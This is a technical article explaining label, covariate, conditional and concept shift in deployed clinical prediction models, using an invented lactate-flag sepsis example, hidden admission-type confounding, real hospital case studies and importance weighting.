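# Label, Covariate and Conditional Shift in Deployed Clinical Models: What Each Remedy Assumes

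## What label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift each hold fixed

A clinical prediction model uses information such as age, vital signs, blood tests and scans to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes they know. Hospitals then use it on new patients, often years later or in another city, who may differ from those it was fitted to. Statisticians call such a difference dataset shift or distribution shift. It can have ordinary causes, such as a winter rise in pneumonia, a laboratory buying a new analyser, or an emergency department beginning to take trauma cases.

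Any of these changes can make a model less accurate, but they need different repairs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input data differ, so they reweight the old patients to resemble the new ones. This helps very little, because the monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient at the two hospitals. Recalibrating the measurements would have solved the problem.

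Anyone who corrects a model before the new patients' outcomes are known must assume that something stayed the same between the old patients and the new ones. Label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift are the usual names for three such assumptions.

### Two ways to write one distribution

Let X be the patient features the model receives as input, and let Y be the outcome, equal to 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise. The source distribution P describes the patients whose data were used to build the model, and the target distribution Q describes the patients on whom the hospital now uses it. P(X) is the mix of patients, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), which the model tries to estimate, is the risk for a patient with given features. P(X|Y) is the distribution of features among patients with the outcome and, separately, among patients without it.

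After deployment, features arrive sooner than outcomes. A lactate result is in the record within the hour, but the outcome may take days or years, and for some patients it never arrives. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, note that outcomes in medicine often depend on the patient's state at some later time, so some records stay incomplete. Until outcomes arrive, the hospital can measure Q(X) but cannot directly measure Q(Y), Q(Y|X) or Q(X|Y). Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, points out that the problem then has no unique answer, because many joint distributions of features and outcomes share the same Q(X). An invariance assumption narrows the possibilities by requiring a named distribution to be the same in source and target.

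The candidates come from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Each pure shift takes one of these products, lets one factor change and keeps the other.

*Covariate shift* changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so the target distribution is Q(X) P(Y|X). The hospital sees a different mix of patients, but patients with the same features have the same risk in both periods. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model built on younger patients and applied to an older population.

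*Label shift* changes P(Y) and keeps P(X|Y) fixed, so the target distribution is Q(Y) P(X|Y). Other names for it are prevalence shift, prior probability shift and target shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model labels 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

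*Conditional shift* changes P(X|Y) and, in its pure form, keeps P(Y) fixed. The disease is as common as before but looks different in the data. Butler and colleagues, who call this case anti-causal features shift, give the example of new imaging equipment that renders the same pathology differently.

*Concept shift* changes P(Y|X) and, in its pure form, leaves P(X) unchanged. When the official criteria for sepsis changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, a patient with the same test results could count as septic under one definition but not the other.

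In a *joint shift*, several of these components change together, and Butler and colleagues consider this the more common situation in healthcare. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found one in dermatology, which they describe in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They trained a classifier of skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency, and the images differed even among those who also had the same diagnosis. Both P(Y) and P(X|Y) had therefore changed. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to about 13.

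Which pure shift is plausible depends partly on whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in causal inference, associate label shift with predicting a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, where diseases produce symptoms. They associate covariate shift with predicting an effect from its causes. A realistic sepsis model fits neither description cleanly, because it would use raised lactate, which is a consequence of sepsis, as well as old age and a weakened immune system, which come before sepsis and make it more likely. Butler and colleagues criticise the classical scheme for treating every input as a covariate, whether it contributes to the disease or results from it.

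### A raised-lactate flag, with invented numbers

A small example shows how the three shifts differ. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often have raised blood lactate, but so do some patients with other conditions, such as a recent seizure. Suppose a sepsis model has a single feature, a flag that is present when lactate is above some limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

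Of 1,000 source patients, 280 have the flag and 140 develop sepsis, including 92 who have the flag. The flag is present in 65.7% of the septic patients (92 of 140) and 21.9% of the others (188 of 860). The risk of sepsis is 32.9% with the flag (92 of 280) and 6.7% without it (48 of 720), and a model fitted to these patients outputs these two risks as its predictions.

In the target period 44% of patients have the flag, up from 28%. Their outcomes have not come in yet.

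Bayes' rule ties the pieces together:

Q(Y=1|X=1) = Q(X=1|Y=1) × Q(Y=1) / Q(X=1)

The flag rate Q(X=1) has risen, so at least one of the other three quantities in this equation must also have changed. The pure shifts differ in which of them they allow to change.

Under covariate shift, the risks of 32.9% and 6.7% still hold, so the sepsis rate in the new mix is 0.44 × 32.9% + 0.56 × 6.7%, or 18.2%. Sepsis has become more common, although the risk given the flag has not changed. By Bayes' rule, P(X|Y) must change as well, and the flag is now present in 79.5% of septic patients.

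Under label shift, the flag rates stay at 65.7% among septic patients and 21.9% among the others, so the overall rate can reach 44% only if the proportion of septic patients, q, rises. Solving 0.657q + 0.219(1 − q) = 0.44 gives q = 50.5%. A flagged patient now has a 75.4% risk of sepsis, because a symptom is more likely to indicate a disease when the disease is common. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains why P(Y|X) need not stay the same under label shift, although a constant P(Y|X) seems reasonable at first because the meaning of each class has not changed.

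Under conditional shift, the sepsis rate stays at 14%, and the whole rise in the flag rate comes from changes in how often the flag appears among septic and non-septic patients. Many combinations of those two rates would produce the rise. If the flag is as common as before in septic patients, its rate in non-septic patients must have risen from 21.9% to 40.5%, and a flagged patient's risk falls to 20.9%. Even if every septic patient were flagged, the risk would be at most 14 in 44, or 31.8%, which is still below the source figure, so P(Y|X) must change here too.

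| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift | Target under one conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the flag | 28% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 14% | 18.2% | 50.5% | 14% |
| Flag rate among septic patients | 65.7% | 79.5% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Flag rate among other patients | 21.9% | 36.1% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Sepsis risk with the flag | 32.9% | 32.9% | 75.4% | 20.9% |
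| Sepsis risk without the flag | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 8.6% |

The names therefore identify what is held fixed, but they are a poor guide to what changes. Label shift, for example, changes far more than the labels. The same observed flag rate is compatible with sepsis rates of 14%, 18.2% and 50.5%, depending entirely on which shift is assumed.

González and colleagues show that label shift and covariate shift coincide when the features separate the two groups perfectly. If every septic patient has the flag and nobody else does, the risk of sepsis is 100% with the flag and zero without it at any prevalence. P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) then both stay fixed while P(X) and P(Y) change. Clinical features seldom separate patients this well, so a hospital usually has to decide which of the two conditionals to assume stays fixed.

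### Calibration and AUROC

Work on these shifts often measures performance by calibration and AUROC, which the shifts affect differently. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% risk have the outcome. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show how little one measure implies about the other, using an ovarian cancer model with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the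 patients is the same, but even a woman at extreme risk would then get a prediction too low to justify advanced surgery.

If left unchanged, the lactate model predicts an average risk of 18.2% in the target period whichever shift has occurred, because its predictions depend only on the flag. Under covariate shift, that average is correct, as are the predicted risks with and without the flag. Covariate shift preserves calibration when the original risks were right, but it can change the AUROC, which here falls from 0.719 to 0.717. Under label shift, the true rate is 50.5% and the model badly underestimates everyone's risk. Its AUROC stays at 0.719 because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each outcome group, and label shift doesn't change those distributions. Under the conditional shift in the table, the model overestimates the average risk (18.2% against 14%) and its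 AUROC drops to 0.626.

### The same names for different changes

The literature does not use these terms consistently. The definitions of label shift and conditional shift given here go back at least to *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), which calls a change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y) generalized target shift. They are still in use, and *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a general-purpose model for tabular data, simulates conditional shift by reweighting cases and rescaling the weights separately within each class. This keeps P(Y) fixed, whereas a single rescaling across all classes would generally change it.

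Other authors use the same terms for a change in P(Y|X). In *Beyond Reweighting*, a study of how well experimental results carry over between sites, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) use "conditional shift" to mean a change in the distribution of outcomes given the observed covariates. Chen and colleagues call such a change "label shift". One of their examples is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer in which one-year relative survival rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013 as treatment improved. A reader who applied Lipton and colleagues' definition of label shift here would assume that P(X|Y) had stayed the same, but better treatment gives no reason to think so. If therapy mainly saves the sickest patients, the survivors as a group will look different on admission.

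Schrouff and colleagues define each shift by an arrow in a causal diagram. Label shift is any direct effect of the environment on Y, including changes in prevalence and in how clinicians assign the diagnosis. They reserve "exclusive label shift" for the case where only P(Y) changes. Covariate shift is any direct effect of the environment on X. In their dermatology diagram the skin condition causes the image, so a new camera counts as covariate shift. But a new camera changes P(X|Y), which is conditional shift under the definitions above.

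The meaning of concept shift can also depend on causal direction. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), following an earlier taxonomy, defines it as a change in P(Y|X) when the features cause the outcome, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed when the outcome causes the features. The second definition is the same as conditional shift.

Some clinical work drops the invariance conditions altogether. In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) use "covariate shift" for any difference in P(X) and "prior probability shift" for any difference in P(Y), regardless of what else changes. These definitions suit their purpose of describing how datasets differ, but don't give a remedy a fixed distribution to rely on. One of their examples of prior probability shift is a model for deep vein thrombosis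 that was developed on hospital specialists' patients and had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the model identifies, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the model clears. Both are properties of P(X|Y), so a pure label shift cannot lower either. If the fall was more than chance, P(X|Y) must also have differed, perhaps because the primary care patients' disease was at an earlier stage. Wan and colleagues also state that earlier authors required P(Y|X) to stay fixed under prior probability shift, but Tasche, González and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues all fix P(X|Y). In the lactate example, the two assumptions lead to sepsis rates of 18.2% and 50.5%.

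*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) likewise lists each shift only by the distribution that changes. On that reading, the same data can contain several shifts, and Reddy and colleagues note that a change in one unobserved variable that influences both features and outcome can produce all of them at once.

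## How a change in an unobserved domain alters the observed data

A hospital that opens a trauma unit begins to admit patients it used to send elsewhere. Their reason for admission may affect both their lactate and their chance of developing sepsis, but a model whose only input is the lactate flag cannot account for that reason. An unrecorded variable like this is an unobserved domain, written U. When the distribution of U differs between source and target, the distributions of the features X, the outcome Y or both can differ too, depending on which of them U influences.

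### Three causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. As Butler and colleagues explain, an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B's values. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For example, the graph U → X → Y has no arrow directly from U to Y, so patients with the same X have the same risk whatever their U.

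Suppose U has a handful of possible values, such as types of admission. Their proportions change from P(U) to Q(U), while patients of any one type stay as they were. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, call this latent subgroup shift, or latent shift for short. Every distribution the hospital can observe is then an average over the types. For the features, the average is

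P(X) = Σᵤ P(u) P(X|u)

The target has the same P(X|u) as the source for each type u, but weights it by Q(u). If the feature distributions differ between types, the overall distribution of X generally changes.

In the first graph, U → X → Y, the types differ in their features, and the features alone determine the risk. P(X) changes for the reason just given. The risk for given features is also an average over types:

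P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(u|X) P(Y|X,u)

The weights P(u|X) change, but P(Y|X) stays fixed because it is a weighted average of P(Y|X,u), which is the same for every u. This is covariate shift. Suppose 20% of one type of patient and 60% of another have the lactate flag, and in both types the risk of sepsis is 32.9% with the flag and 6.7% without it. If the second type grows from 20% to 60% of admissions, the flag rate rises from 28% to 44% and the sepsis rate from 14% to 18.2%. These are the covariate shift figures from the earlier table.

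The second graph, U → Y → X, reverses the roles. In the earlier pneumonia example, U would be the season. The matching averages are

P(Y) = Σᵤ P(u) P(Y|u)

P(X|Y) = Σᵤ P(u|Y) P(X|Y,u)

P(Y) changes with the proportions of the types. U can affect the features only through the outcome, so P(X|Y,u) is the same for every u. P(X|Y) therefore stays fixed, and the result is label shift.

In the third graph, U is a confounder, with arrows to both X and Y. There is usually an arrow between X and Y as well, but its direction does not affect the calculation. P(X) and P(Y) both change, as before. But P(Y|X,u) now differs between types, so a change in the weights P(u|X) changes P(Y|X). P(X|Y) changes too, because P(X|Y,u) also varies with u. All four distributions can therefore change at once, although with three or more types some of the changes may cancel. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in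 the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues) starts from the same average and concludes that neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption suits this case.

In the third graph, the joint distribution within each type, P(X,Y|U), stays fixed. But Reddy and colleagues point out that nobody can see this invariance in the recorded data, because the data don't include U.

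### Admission type in the lactate example

The invented hospital has two types of admission. Of type 0 patients, 20% have the flag, and their risk of sepsis is 5% without it and 20% with it. Type 1 patients are sicker. Of these, 60% have the flag, and their risk of sepsis is 20% without it and 50% with it. Type 1 makes up 20% of admissions in the source and 60% in the target.

| | Type 0, both periods | Type 1, both periods | All source patients | All target patients |
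|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the flag | 20% | 60% | 28% | 44% |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 8% | 38% | 14% | 26% |
| Flag rate among septic patients | 50% | 78.9% | 65.7% | 75.4% |
| Flag rate among other patients | 17.4% | 48.4% | 21.9% | 33.0% |
| Sepsis risk with the flag | 20% | 50% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Sepsis risk without the flag | 5% | 20% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

Every figure for the hospital as a whole has changed, although nothing changed within either type. For example, the average risk among flagged patients rises from 32.9% to 44.5% because a much larger share of them are type 1. In 1,000 source patients, 280 have the flag, and 120 of those (42.9%) are type 1. In 1,000 target patients, 440 have the flag, and 360 of those (81.8%) are type 1. In both populations, flagged patients have a 50% risk if they are type 1 and a 20% risk if they are the other type.

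Neither pure shift gives the right answer here. From the flag rate of 44%, a hospital that assumed covariate shift would infer that 18.2% of patients have sepsis, and one that assumed label shift would infer 50.5%. The true rate is 26%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error of each assumption in general. For covariate shift it is

P(Y|X) − Q(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X,u) [P(u|X) − Q(u|X)]

For flagged patients this comes to 20% × (57.1% − 18.2%) + 50% × (42.9% − 81.8%), or about −11.7 percentage points. More data would not reduce the error, because the formula already describes the whole population.

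The unchanged model has an AUROC of 0.712 in the target, compared with 0.719 in the source. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would see almost no change, even though the average predicted risk is nearly 8 points too low.

If the hospital had recorded admission type and given it to the model, this would have been ordinary covariate shift, because the risk for a given flag and type is the same in both periods. Without admission type, the hospital cannot work out the 44.5% from the flag rate alone and would need other recorded variables that carry information about U.

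### When the fitted relationship points the wrong way

Mixing the types also distorts the relationship the model learns. In the source, flagged patients have 4.9 times the risk of unflagged ones, but the ratio is 4 within type 0 and 2.5 within type 1. The overall ratio is higher than both because type 1 patients are flagged more often and have a higher risk regardless of lactate.

If the confounding is strong enough, the overall relationship can have the opposite sign to the one in every subgroup, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues produced it by simulating several environments, each with a different average value of a hidden variable U that influences both X and Y. Y rose with X within each environment, but a linear regression of Y on X fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards.

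Equations from the same paper's other simulations show how this can happen. Apart from random noise, X = 0.3U and Y = X − 2U. With U held fixed, raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. If U averages −2 in one environment and 2 in another, average X rises from −0.6 in the first to 0.6 in the second, but average Y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. If U varies little within each environment, a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down, while the trend within each environment slopes up. The pooled line would therefore rank cases in the wrong order within a single new environment of the same kind.

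Three methods designed for changing environments (invariant risk minimisation, variance risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation) behaved much like the ordinary regression. Information about U did help. The regression recovered the upward slope when Reddy and colleagues gave it summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean and quantiles. Adding a covariate that carried information about U improved the predictions further, and a regression given U itself had the lowest error. Reddy and colleagues deliberately set the environments' averages of U far apart, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one occurs.

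Reddy and colleagues analyzed eight real datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular prediction tasks that include hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension. Each dataset is divided into environments. Using mutual information, which is zero when the environment makes no difference, they estimated how strongly the environment is related to the features, to the outcome, and to each of these once the other is known. All four estimates were above zero in all eight datasets, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding.

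The estimates for P(Y|X) are hard to believe. Seven of the eight lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but no variable can supply more than one bit of information about a yes/no outcome. These values are probably an artifact of the estimation method. Repeating the calculation on ten random subsets, as Reddy and colleagues did, would not remove an error that affects every subset. The estimates for the other three distributions range from 0.019 to 0.412, which is possible.

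Even if all four distributions did change, a hidden confounder would be only one explanation. A new scanner that arrived just as a disease became more common could also change all four. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest possible confounders for each dataset. For hypertension, where the environments are ranges of body mass index, it listed socioeconomic status, access to healthcare and genetic predisposition. These are sensible guesses, but nobody measured them. The benchmarks are therefore consistent with widespread hidden confounding but don't establish it.

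### What changes in hospitals

Latent shift is a change in who the patients are. Hospitals also change how they measure, treat and classify the same patients, which can change the distributions within each type of patient. Butler and colleagues sort the causes of shift into three groups: changes in population; changes in exposure, selection and observation; and changes in definitions. They place treatment policy under exposure, but it is easier to follow when discussed separately from recording.

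Changes in patient mix and referral most closely resemble the lactate example. The arrival of COVID-19 produced a similar jump in real hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses reported that there were too many.

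Wong and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the cancellation of elective surgery and to more severe illness among the remaining patients. The published counts suggest that both mattered. The number of inpatients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to about 14%. The number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the hospitals must also have had more patients whose condition triggered alerts. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, and without outcome data we cannot tell from the alert rate whether P(Y|X), P(X|Y) or neither stayed the same.

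Route of admission could serve as U. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the same model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. By the Sepsis-3 definition, sepsis occurred in 10.0% of encounters with admission through the emergency department, 2.2% of those with admission after an operation, and 0.3% of those that ended in discharge from the emergency department. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and the model can easily rank most of those patients below the septic ones. A hospital with fewer such visits would probably report a lower AUROC, even if the model performed identically within each route.

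A difference in patient mix can also affect a model's transfer between hospitals more in one direction than the other. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied models that predict death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models built at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models built at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. Subasri and colleagues suggest that the community hospitals' larger share of nursing home patients may be part of the reason.

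#### Equipment and recording practice

A new device or observer can alter a patient's record even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which a clinic measures but patients elsewhere may report themselves, and the Glasgow coma scale, a score of consciousness that can vary with the assessor.

New equipment does not always cause a detectable shift, and other changes can cause one too. Laboratories at two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, but Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. They did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of tests changed for BNP and D-dimer, which doctors measure when they suspect heart failure and blood clots, respectively. Their detector compares the model's outputs rather than the raw results, so it could miss a change in troponin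 values that barely affected the predictions.

The BNP and D-dimer cases concern what staff chose to record. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of change. It distinguishes the features staff could have observed from those they did observe, and calls the process that connects the two "clinical presence". This process includes how often staff examine a patient and which tests they order. In a clinical presence shift, the process changes, but the distribution of the underlying features stays the same, and so does the distribution of the outcome given those features and the pattern of observation. The recorded P(X) still changes, and so does P(Y|X) as estimated from the record.

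Lactate is a good example, because doctors do not order it for everyone. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, a study of US hospitals, the proportion of patients with suspected sepsis who had a lactate test within 24 hours rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017. SEP-1, a national quality measure for sepsis care, came into force during that period, but the study found no clear effect of it on the trend. If the invented hospital treats untested patients as having no flag, the same relative increase in testing would raise its flag rate from 28% to 39%, assuming the newly tested patients had raised lactate as often as the others. The real increase would probably be smaller, since doctors tend to test the sickest patients first. The meaning of an absent flag would also change, because it would more often reflect a normal result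 and less often a missing one.

New equipment can change what is recorded. In *Impact of Point-of-Care Lactate Testing for Sepsis on Bundle Adherence*, an emergency department introduced bedside lactate testing. Results came back sooner and staff repeated the test more often, but mortality did not change detectably. A model that used the number of lactate tests as a sign of severity would have rated patients as sicker after the change.

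Jeanselme and colleagues tested the effect of recording practice using data on 31,692 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston hospital. Among patients who went on to do well, staff ordered fewer tests for those admitted at weekends than for similar patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers trained some survival models on weekday patients and others on weekend patients, then compared the two on the same weekend patients using the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times. For predictions over seven days, the C-indexes differed by 0.032 when the models did not use the timing and absence of tests, by 0.015 when they received this information as extra inputs, and by 0.014 when they also learned to predict which tests would come next, and when.

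From this, Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring recording patterns does not make a model more transportable, contrary to common practice. The result is suggestive, but the standard deviations of these differences were between 0.011 and 0.017, about as large as the gaps between the models. They also acknowledge that weekend patients have worse outcomes, so recording was not the only difference.

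#### Treatment policy

Models often use treatments as features, and a treatment reflects a doctor's judgement as well as the patient's condition. Butler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead and uses prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. One clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there strongly predicts severe dementia. Another clinic prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained at the first clinic would overestimate the risk for patients at the second, even if the two groups had the same disease at the same stage.

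Policies on testing can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a health service widens its criteria for lung cancer screening and finds some cancers earlier. Patients have then lost less weight on average when they are diagnosed, so weight loss becomes a weaker sign of the disease. In the lactate example, a rule to give every flagged patient antibiotics at once might prevent some cases of sepsis, which would lower the risk of sepsis among flagged patients without changing the flag rate.

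#### Outcome definitions

The definition of an outcome can change, as it did when the sepsis criteria moved from inflammation to organ dysfunction. *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques* notes that the older criteria lacked specificity, because inflammatory responses also occur in several conditions without infection. Sepsis-3, the current definition, requires suspected or proven infection and an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly organs are failing.

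Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and predictions, and both the prevalence and the AUROC changed with the definition. Sepsis-3 classed 2.9% of encounters as sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.89. A definition based on SEP-1 classed 1.2%, with an AUROC of 0.94. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, classed 2.0%, with an AUROC of 0.85.

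P(X) did not change, because the patients and their records were identical. P(Y) and P(Y|X) both changed. The different AUROCs mean that P(X|Y) changed as well, since a pure label shift would have left them equal. A hospital that moved from one of these definitions to another would therefore have a concept shift that monitoring the inputs would never detect.

*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, suggests that a broader definition of sepsis may include milder cases that are harder to tell from other patients. That would fit the high AUROC of SEP-1, the narrowest of the three definitions. It does not explain why the Adult Sepsis Event definition had a lower AUROC than the broader Sepsis-3, so which patients a definition includes must matter as well as how many.

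### The same data from different causes

Suppose the hospital later obtains the outcomes for the target period and finds that 26% of patients had sepsis, with a risk of 44.5% among those with the flag and 11.4% among the rest. A rise in type 1 admissions would account for these figures exactly, but so would a quite different explanation.

In the second story, sepsis has become more common for some other reason, and at the same time the laboratory has bought an analyser that reads slightly high. With the old analyser, the flag would still have been present in 65.7% of septic patients and 21.9% of the others, for an overall rate of 33.3%. The new analyser pushes some borderline patients over the limit, adding a flag for 28% of the septic patients and 14% of the non-septic patients who would otherwise have had none. The flag rates become 75.4% and 33.0%, the same as in the first story. The joint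 distribution of X and Y is also identical, so no test that uses only the flag and the outcome could distinguish the two stories, however many patients it included.

The remedies are different, though. If the analyser is at fault, the laboratory should correct its readings, and the model will still need an adjustment for the higher sepsis rate. If the cause is the mix of admissions, the readings are accurate, and "correcting" them would remove flags from patients whose lactate really is raised. The hospital should instead find a way to account for admission type. Rerunning stored blood samples on the old analyser would show which explanation is correct, and the purchase records and admissions register might too.

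Selection can produce a similar pattern. Suppose emergency department staff begin to send home half of the patients who have neither the flag nor any sign of sepsis. This removes 336 of the 672 patients who had no flag and did not develop sepsis, leaving 664 of the original 1,000 patients in the data. Among those who remain, the flag rate is 42%, the sepsis rate is 21%, and the risk without the flag has risen from 6.7% to 12.5%, although no one's lactate or risk of sepsis has changed. The right response depends on whom the model is for. If it is for admitted patients, the higher risk is correct and the model needs updating. If staff use it to decide whom to admit, the original risks still apply, and refitting the model to admitted patients would make it worse.

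Butler and colleagues point out that a change in P(Y|X) may come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder, or selection, and that each needs its own solution. Wan and colleagues find the same difficulty with measurement, because an analyst cannot tell random error from systematic bias using only the distribution of the predictors or outcomes.

Counting everything as part of U, including the make of the analyser, would not avoid the problem. The proportion of patients tested on the new analyser would go from zero to 100%, which is formally a latent shift. But the source would contain no patients tested on the new analyser, and so no information about how its readings relate to sepsis. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that every type of patient present in the target also occur in the source. Under that requirement, a hospital can still learn from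 old data about a type of patient that has become more common.

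## Reweighting patients to correct for covariate shift

When a kind of patient becomes more common, the old records still contain examples of that kind, but in the wrong proportion. Importance weighting corrects the proportion. It counts some source patients as more than one person and others as less, so that the source has the same mix of features as the target. The importance weight of a patient with features x is

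w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of those features in the source and the target.

In the lactate example, flagged patients make up 28% of the source and 44% of the target, so each one counts as 0.44/0.28, or 1.57 patients. Each unflagged patient counts as 0.56/0.72, or 0.78. The 92 septic patients with the flag now count as 144.6 and the 48 without it as 37.3, which gives a sepsis rate of 18.2%. The risk given the flag stays at 32.9%, because all flagged patients have the same weight, which cancels out. These match the covariate shift figures in the first table and are correct only if that assumption holds. If the real cause is the change in admission types, the true sepsis rate is 26% and the true risk given the flag is 44.5%.

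### Why the weights work

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when a model predicts f(x) and the outcome turns out to be y, such as the squared difference between them. The hospital wants to know the average loss among target patients. Statisticians call this average the target risk, which has nothing to do with a patient's risk of sepsis. It can be rewritten in two steps:

Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

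= Σ p(x) p(y|x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(f(x), y)

The last line is an average over source patients, whose outcomes the hospital knows, with each patient weighted by w(x). The first step replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x), which the covariate shift assumption allows. The second step multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires overlap, meaning that p(x) is not zero for any patient who can appear in the target.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) states the same two conditions and stresses that the model f need not be correct. The relationship between features and outcome must be the same in the source and target, but it need not be known. The source outcomes must also come from a fair sample of patients, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* addresses the case where hospitals record outcomes selectively.

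Replacing the loss with y in the weighted average of source patients gives an estimate of the target's outcome rate. In the paper on invariance assumptions, Tasche suggests checking this estimate against a more familiar one, the average predicted risk among target patients. In the lactate example both are 18.2%. A disagreement would point to a badly fitted model or badly estimated weights. Agreement is not evidence that covariate shift holds, because both estimates assume it.

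### Estimating the weights

With a single flag, the hospital can find the weights by counting. With dozens of features, most combinations occur once or never, and estimating p(x) and q(x) separately becomes very hard. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients:

1. Pool the features of source and target patients and label each patient by origin. The outcomes play no part.
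2. Fit a model, often a logistic regression, for the probability that a patient with features x comes from the target.
3. Convert this probability to odds, P(target|x) / P(source|x), and multiply by the number of source patients divided by the number of target patients.
4. Give each source patient the resulting weight.

Suppose 280 of the hospital's 1,000 source patients and 220 of its 500 target patients have the flag. Among flagged patients, the odds of coming from the target are 220 to 280, or 0.786. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives 1.57, the weight found earlier. Leaving out the multiplication would halve every weight. This would not affect an ordinary weighted regression, which depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, but it would halve an estimated average loss unless the hospital divided by the sum of the weights.

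The classifier has to estimate probabilities well, not just tell the two groups apart. If it is too simple, the weighted source will still differ from the target. An easy check is to compare the two groups after weighting, on each feature and on important combinations of features. This requires no target outcomes.

### Overlap and effective sample size

Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted patients can dominate the result. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted patients:

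n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the actual number of patients when all the weights are equal. In the lactate example it is 887 out of 1,000, a modest loss. The loss is much larger if one kind of patient makes up 1% of the source and half of the target. Each of the ten such patients in the source sample then has a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 40. A single wrongly recorded outcome among those ten would count as 50 errors.

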